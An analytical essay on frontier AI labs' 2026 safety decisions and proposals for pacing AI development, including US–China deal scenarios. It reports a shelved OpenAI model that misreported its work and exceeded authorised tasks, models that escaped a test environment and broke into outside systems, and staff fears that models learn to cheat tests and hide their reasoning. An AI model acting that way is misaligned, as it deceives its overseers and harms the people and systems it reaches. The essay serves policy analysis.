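Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on Anthropic's commitments and that abandoning them makes future coordination harder, among companies and with governments. If one company can withdraw a promise when the race gets close, its competitors have less reason to slow down in exchange for its next promise. Still, a company that knows it would break a promise under pressure does better to say so beforehand, and Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for that.

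### A model held back

Seven months later, OpenAI held back a model while its competitors were close behind. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, but the company shelved it on 28 September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar."

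The model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less easily on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not name. The decision came at an awkward time, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

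OpenAI had already been slowing down. In August it delayed an earlier Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. It also paused two weeks of training and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. That same month Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors, said its own models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

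In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company now wanted stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and a safety review before each new stage of use, requirements that "slow the pace of model releases." Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

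This counts against the simplest version of the premise, in which a company with a close rival can never wait. OpenAI did wait, and Google and Anthropic both moved ahead of it before it released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

But OpenAI lost little by waiting. The replacement arrived at most seven weeks after the original could have, and the race is so close that OpenAI could mostly catch up with one release. A company can also keep improving a model, and perhaps use it to help build the next one, before releasing it. The training pauses in August are therefore better evidence of restraint, because the progress that leads to takeoff comes from training.

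OpenAI's motives were probably mixed as well. In July two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another had got into an Australian health database. Governments were watching closely, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. An assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions would also have been a bad product.

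### What the staff say

On 24 November Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the employees worried that training which rewards models for passing tests also teaches them to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning. Some thought the companies could fix this, while others wanted them to stop training. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

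OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model in-house did not by itself make it safe, and that Anthropic might hold back "even when it costs us," according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

Anthropic's point about internal models matters for takeoff because in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does its damage inside OpenBrain before any customer has used it. A company that responded to these fears by withholding its best models from the public and using them for research would look cautious while taking the risk described in the scenario.

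The Axios report is good evidence that people close to the models are frightened, but weaker evidence of the part that rivals play. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, but a company without competitors might do that too. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, made the connection to rivals more directly, saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). People who resign in protest are not a typical sample of staff, though they are freer to speak.

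No one has observed the same company with and without rivals, and events in 2026 are a poor substitute for that comparison. The three leading American labs stayed within about two months of one another all year. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and later both it and OpenAI became more cautious. Since the gap hardly changed, it can't explain why these two changes went in opposite directions. The growing abilities of the labs' models and the summer's break-ins are more likely explanations for the later caution. A better test would track how much staff time and compute the labs gave to safety as their leads grew and shrank, but companies don't publish those figures.

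### When competition rewards safety

A close rival can also make a company more careful, because customers can take their business there. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. Much safety work makes the product better, because customers want models that follow instructions and tell the truth. The paper cites Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave wrong information about fares. A business that can lose money this way has a reason to pay more for a reliable model.

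On this view, the effect of competition depends on which kind of work wins more business. If another month of work on reliability attracts more customers than a month on raw ability, a company in a close race will choose reliability. This could explain OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra about as well as conscience could. OpenAI could expect business customers to mind if an assistant lied about its work, and those customers had good alternatives from Anthropic and Google.

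Customers don't always want more caution, though. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Defense Department on safety grounds. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) took this as a sign that when one company refuses, another is likely to step in. If Anthropic had had no close competitor, the department would have had to accept the company's terms or do without a leading model.

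Reputation is harder to assess, because almost any cautious decision can also serve a company's interests. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin's list included Anthropic's huge purchases of compute, the weaker scaling policy and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei replied with choices that had cost the company money, including strict filters on biology questions, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The remark about second place is the reasoning behind the Saviour's Trap, and a company with a reputation for safety can use that reasoning to justify going faster.

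Liability also works better for ordinary accidents than for disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. Even if courts always found the right culprit, the company would have too little reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies currently neglect the research needed to understand unlikely catastrophes, because the race for market dominance keeps them focused on short-term goals.

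These rewards would probably weaken during takeoff. Customers can compare public models and leave a company whose product misbehaves, but they can't judge a model that the company uses only for its own research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's most dangerous choices involve such internal models, and its advantage over its rivals comes from research speed. Insurers and investors could still reward caution if outside reviewers told them enough about the company's internal work. METR has begun such reviews, but Anthropic could redact what METR published about it. Anthropic withheld information partly because it might help other developers go faster.

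## Slowing down with a lead, or by agreement

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. The Institute for Progress notes that their letter called for international coordination. OpenAI responded that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to slow it down, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

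People who want to slow down disagree about how to do it with a rival close behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks democracies can slow down by the length of their lead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, doubts that Americans will ever think their lead is big enough. The AI Futures Project thinks the lead is much too short to make AI safe, and wants the American and Chinese governments to slow down together.

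### Spending the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he came to favour a slowdown. He saw little point in a pause when people first called for one in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have plenty to study. AI has also been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Amodei feared that a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

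His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, which Anthropic has promised to do. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can check compliance.

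Only the second step has a fixed limit. Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pass them. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and China keeps its present speed. If American labs stop completely, China catches up in seven months. If they continue at half speed, China catches up in 14 months, during which they make seven months of progress. Either way, American progress is delayed by seven months in total, though the gentler slowdown lasts longer.

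Amodei therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. He wants one or two years, and by his own rule the lead is enough for one year only if the gap is the full 12 months.

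In his second essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads the first reason as an objection to America pausing alone. He wishes Amodei would say whether an indefinite pause that included everyone would be desirable, since that would remove the danger of China getting ahead and leave only the other two reasons to justify opposing a pause.

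### Six weeks of delay, three days of progress

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and Mathur reports that no incident prompted the delay. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and built tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

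*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Six weeks shrinks to days because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its research continues. Its staff keep looking for better algorithms, and the January run can use whatever they find. The company mainly loses the extra help its researchers would have had from the new model during those six weeks. As an invented example, suppose its present models give a progress multiplier of 1.4 and the new one would give 1.5. For 42 days research then runs at 93% of the speed it would have reached, so the company loses

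42 × (1 − 1.4/1.5) = 2.8 days.

The same calculation explains how Anthropic could accept the delay. Customers may get the next model six weeks late. Mathur reports that Amodei called this substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American labs. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic's research falls only a few days behind where it would have been.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that starts with a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, the delay would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

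A waiting period slows research more than a delayed training run does, because it makes researchers use older models every time a new one is trained. The size of the effect depends on how quickly AI is improving. If AI's multiplier on research speed doubles every two years, a three-month wait makes research about 8% slower. If it doubles every three months, the same wait cuts the speed in half. The rule would therefore slow research only a little before takeoff, but a lot during a fast one. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development much should also expect the rule to slow them down only a little.

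### How large a lead is large enough

When Qian visited Washington, several people told her that the US should tighten its controls on China, get further ahead and then feel more comfortable about slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If a larger lead is always better, it never becomes acceptable to use some of it to slow down.

Qian thinks this happens because people's fears go beyond the measured gap between models. She lists six Chinese advantages that people cite. Three are inputs to AI: talent, electricity and data. The other three concern what happens once a model is built: commercialisation, the use of open-weight models, and diffusion, meaning how widely people and businesses adopt AI.

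Of 100 Chinese-born researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, though some well-known researchers have returned to China. Salaries at Chinese labs are about an eighth of those at American labs, and researchers there have less compute for experiments. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips.

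China's supposed advantage in data comes partly from its surveillance system and closed platforms. Qian replies that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so labs in both countries pretrain mostly on the same Western internet. Companies also increasingly depend on later stages of training, which need specialised data and practice tasks. These stages took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and are projected to take 55% by late 2026. China's industry for producing such data is young, and its labs still buy some of what they need.

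These rebuttals are strongest for a short slowdown. A shift in where researchers choose to live would take years to affect the frontier, so it gives little reason to reject a pause of several months. Such a shift matters more over a decade, as Dean's story about robots and chip factories suggests. China's other strengths are also harder to dismiss if America slows down alone for ten years.

China doesn't seem to have much of an advantage in commercialisation. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Open weights have made Chinese models popular around the world, including in America, but open-weight models are hard to make money from. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice that many every week. Chatbot users are only one measure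 of diffusion, and China could still be ahead in factories or robotics.

None of the last three advantages would by itself let China build superintelligence sooner. They matter to anyone worried about losing markets or influence, and a pause at the frontier might make them matter more, because other countries would choose between models on price and availability instead of capability. But Amodei's limit depends on a Chinese project pulling ahead in capability. If China is weaker than people think, that is less likely in the near future and America could slow down for longer, but the limit would still apply.

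Qian's criticism is more damaging to the idea that the US should widen its lead before slowing down. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, saying that the US was six to nine months ahead and "really, every month counts." Amodei estimates roughly the same lead but thinks the US has room to slow down. People who agree on the size of the lead can therefore disagree about whether any of it can be spared, which supports Qian's view that too small a lead isn't the only problem.

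How America extends its lead also matters. Export controls might slow China without making American AI more dangerous. Using AI to speed up American research would widen the lead in research progress by bringing on the takeoff that people want to slow down. Amodei has at least begun to slow down with the present lead, so the criticism applies more to officials who want to win first than to him.

### Whether China slows when America does

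Amodei's limit is based on the assumption that China would keep its present speed if American labs slowed down. *How to pace the US frontier*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, argues that China would slow down too, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped.

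If that is right, China would move at between a third and two thirds of its present speed, making four to eight months' worth of progress in a year. The US could then halt completely for a year, rather than only four to eight months, without losing its lead.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at compute. It uses the term "drafting" for how Chinese labs benefit from following American ones, as a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. Chinese labs draft by distilling American models, but also by learning which methods worked or buying training data that has become cheaper since American labs first paid for it.

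The Institute for Progress estimated that having about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese labs should give the leading American labs a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has risen with compute. Distillation appears to cut that lead by about six and a half months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measures. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole helps Chinese labs somewhat more than distillation alone.

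The 13-month figure is uncertain. At the growth rate in Dean's compute forecast, a sixteenfold advantage would amount to a lead of 27 months. Researchers also have little evidence on how much distillation helps. But both calculations imply that Chinese models are closer to American ones than China's own chips would allow.

This is an imperfect guide to what would happen in a pause. Chinese labs could keep distilling American models that were already public, and would gain the most from those still ahead of their own. They might therefore approach the public frontier at close to their usual speed and slow down only when they had nothing left to copy. A pause would do more to stop China from pulling far ahead than to stop it from catching up. Unreleased American models would be harder to copy, so China might take longer to match them.

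This still helps Amodei's case for pacing. He warns that Chinese projects could pass American ones and keep going. Mowshowitz makes the same distinction in saying that America has more room to slow down than Amodei allows, especially if the worry is that China would then push the frontier far ahead by itself. If Chinese labs slowed down once they caught up, American labs could start again at that point without being far behind.

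Some ways of slowing down would shorten the lead more than others. If a sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth 13 months of lead and each halving shortens the lead equally, giving up half of America's compute would eventually shorten it by a little over three months. Delaying public releases might not shorten it at all. If American labs held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would start learning from them six months later, so the gap between the two countries' public models might hardly change. But such a delay would not slow takeoff if companies kept using the models for research.

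American companies are also trying to make copying harder. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic believes its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways round them. The defences mostly hide a model's reasoning, but a coding agent's actions remain visible, and a Chinese lab can train on those and check the results by running the code. Coding, the skill that matters most for automating research, may therefore be the easiest for Chinese labs to copy. In September, Anthropic disclosed that Alibaba had collected 151 million exchanges in a campaign aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.

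Successful defences should increase America's lead, but they would also weaken the argument that China slows down whenever America does, because China would depend less on new American models. The same policy therefore makes it harder for an American government to have both a larger lead and a rival that slows down in response.

### Rules for American labs alone

Amodei's limit doesn't include a way to slow down competing American labs. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind said in September that they supported Amodei's proposal. That support is easier to give because it doesn't commit any lab to slowing down first.

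The AI Futures Project proposes four kinds of domestic rule. The simplest is a temporary halt that would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. They would keep earning money from existing models but could not train better ones. The project sees this as a stopgap.

The second option divides up each company's compute. For example, at least 70% might go to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish almost everything they did with the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors could use too.

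American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, so 5% of American compute would be 80% of the Chinese total. The published safety research would probably add something to American progress, but a rule this strict would use up the American lead if China didn't adopt a similar one.

Under the third option, companies could use an AI model for research only after some time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. This is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. The delay would also let the public use each model, and learn about its faults, before the company used it to build the next one.

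The fourth option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a set maximum. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best option if the assessors did their job well, because it would slow companies most when they were doing something dangerous. But it would also be the easiest rule for a government to abuse or for a company to argue its way out of.

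In an AI Futures Project example with three leading companies, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%. Good regulation lowers it to 40% while keeping America ahead of China. The project converts this to an average risk of about 1% per company per month.

Three companies running that risk for 18 months would produce a total risk of about 42%. Slowing down lengthens the period, and if it lasted 30 months, the monthly limit would have to be about 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. A regulator that set a monthly limit and ignored the length of takeoff could let companies run more total risk by going slower. These numbers are illustrative. Even 40% would be an extraordinary risk, but the AI Futures Project considers it about as low as America could get in this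 example without China's cooperation.

The project wants domestic rules even if China doesn't follow at first, for several reasons. China might adopt similar rules for its own safety, and American experience with them would help in later negotiations. Domestic rules could even protect America's lead. American companies can't yet defend their models against a determined government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it soon after they build it, much as it steals Agent-2 from OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. Slowing down while improving security could leave America further ahead when it matters most.

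The best time to start slowing down is less clear. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late in takeoff, when researchers would have more capable AI to study and help them. It is confident that strict rules should apply once AI fully automates coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether strict rules would be good now, but all would start with mild ones so that regulators could practise.

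### A deal between the two governments

Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety work might be enough, whereas Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years, even with AI helping on the research. This is their most important disagreement, because America might be able to get one extra year alone, but no likely lead over China is long enough for ten years of work.

Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the deal he has in mind, in a scenario where governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

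The story begins with a race much like the one in *AI 2027*. After a series of alarming new models in the late 2020s, American officials become convinced that they have no control over events. Analysts tell them that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage, so the president offers China joint regulation, and China accepts.

The story's American leaders make good decisions because the story is meant to describe the best course available. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that everyone else follows their own interests and cheats if it benefits them. China signs the agreement because it shares the fear of losing control of AI and because it is losing the race, so a tie would be an improvement. The United States gives up the chance of winning in return for control over a rival it could not otherwise persuade to slow down.

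The two governments first take control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and searches for large data centres. Almost all the chips go to licensed sites that both countries can inspect. In the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, they stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use those AIs in heavily guarded data centres to work on alignment.

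Plan A also deals with competition among companies by making them publish all their AI research, which lets dozens of firms around the world catch up. A company could not keep a discovery to itself for long, so it would have less reason to rush. Most of the added time comes after AI has started to do research, so the plan lengthens takeoff as well as delaying superintelligence. The economy would still roughly double every year, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

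The delays these proposals would bring differ enormously:

| Proposal | Who slows down | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Anthropic | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using new models for research | A leading lab, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | American labs, by law | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months |
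| Halt until China catches up | All American labs | About a year |
| Plan A | The United States and China, then other countries | 10 years to superintelligence |

The shorter delays come from a model, and the one-year delay comes from a judgement about China. The ten-year delay is an assumption of the story, because governments in it choose when to allow superintelligence.

In Plan B, one of the AI Futures Project's alternatives, America develops AI as slowly as it can without losing and tries to slow China down. Lifland would use this plan only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. In Plan D, another alternative, the companies simply race.

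Plan S is a longer shutdown, and Lifland cites a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as an example. Like Plan A, MIRI's agreement would have America and China monitor chips, but it would halt progress towards superintelligence instead of managing a gradual increase in AI capabilities. It would also restrict research that could make dangerous AI possible with less compute, whereas Plan A would make research public. MIRI's approach gives safety researchers more time and would be better if even human-level AI is too dangerous to build in large numbers, but it requires the agreement to last longer.

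Astral Codex Ten explains why Plan A doesn't wait fifty years. Arms control treaties tend to break down. The START treaties between America and Russia lasted decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so training dangerous AI gets cheaper and harder to detect. If the agreement fails, a plan that used the time to build safer AI will still have made some progress.

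### Cheating

The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. If China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, as estimated earlier, the 1.5% that inspectors miss would be 42,000. That is enough for a serious research project, and by the time of a deal China would probably have many more chips to hide.

The project calculates that such a secret programme would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates of the value of compute and researchers, used earlier to calculate DeepCent's speed, allow a rough check. By these estimates, a programme with 1.5% of a country's chips would work at about 5% of the speed it would reach with all of them, so it would take about 20 years to do what the full national effort could do in one. The estimates were meant for much larger projects, but the result is consistent with the claim that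 hiding chips would be a slow way to win.

Publishing research makes the calculation less reassuring, because the secret project could use everyone else's algorithms and save its chips for work it didn't want to share. Its advantage would be greatest if someone found a much more efficient way to train AI. Plan A limits this danger by making companies rely more on added compute than on new algorithms, but no one can control when such a discovery happens.

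Inspection also has to cover what the chips are doing. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres without trusting their owners would take one to two years to get ready. The AI Futures Project suggests that without it, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, which would be far more expensive than a domestic rule that let companies keep serving customers.

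If the deal collapsed, the chips that both countries had kept building could suddenly be used for research, and takeoff might be faster than if nobody had slowed down. Plan A addresses this with mutually assured compute destruction, under which each side can destroy the other's AI chips if the agreement ends. That might discourage cheating, but it also gives each government a reason to strike early if it thinks the other is about to. Inspectors can reduce such fears by showing what the other side is doing, but they can't ensure that a government responds sensibly if they find something alarming.

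### Whether either government would agree

Semafor's *View* compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his team had aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped people with better political skills would build on it. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan and calls it plausible enough to aim for, but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of the chances, according to Lawfare.

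A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* suggested that a government that really believed superintelligence was near might take over the AI companies. That would end the race among American labs, as the merger in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending does, but officials who controlled everything might become less willing to share control with China.

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments both reacted badly to Amodei's first essay. President Trump opposed slowing down and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). Alberto reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that a Chinese state newspaper described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. China's reaction was predictable, since the essay asked for its cooperation and also for tighter controls on it.

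Even so, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's upcoming meeting that month. Amodei later praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, but the two governments could use it to check whether an accident was really an attack.

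Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks America should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, and should offer to drop the throttling if both countries slow down. Anthropic also expects American strength to help in safety talks, but it wants democracies to stay ahead, while Plan A offers China a tie. If Salib is right, American strength could get China to negotiate, but China would sign only a deal that gave it a way out of second place.

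A threat can also backfire, because China could respond to tighter controls by spending more on its own chips, leaving it with less to fear from the next threat. America's bargaining position is probably strongest while China still depends on foreign chips.

The two governments could prepare for a deal without deciding to make one. The Institute for Progress recommends that they use their existing talks on AI to agree on guidelines for rapid progress and develop ways to check compliance. If they had started building the monitoring technology in December 2026, it would have been ready between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. In August, Kokotajlo forecast that AI would fully automate coding in about May 2028, in the middle of that period.
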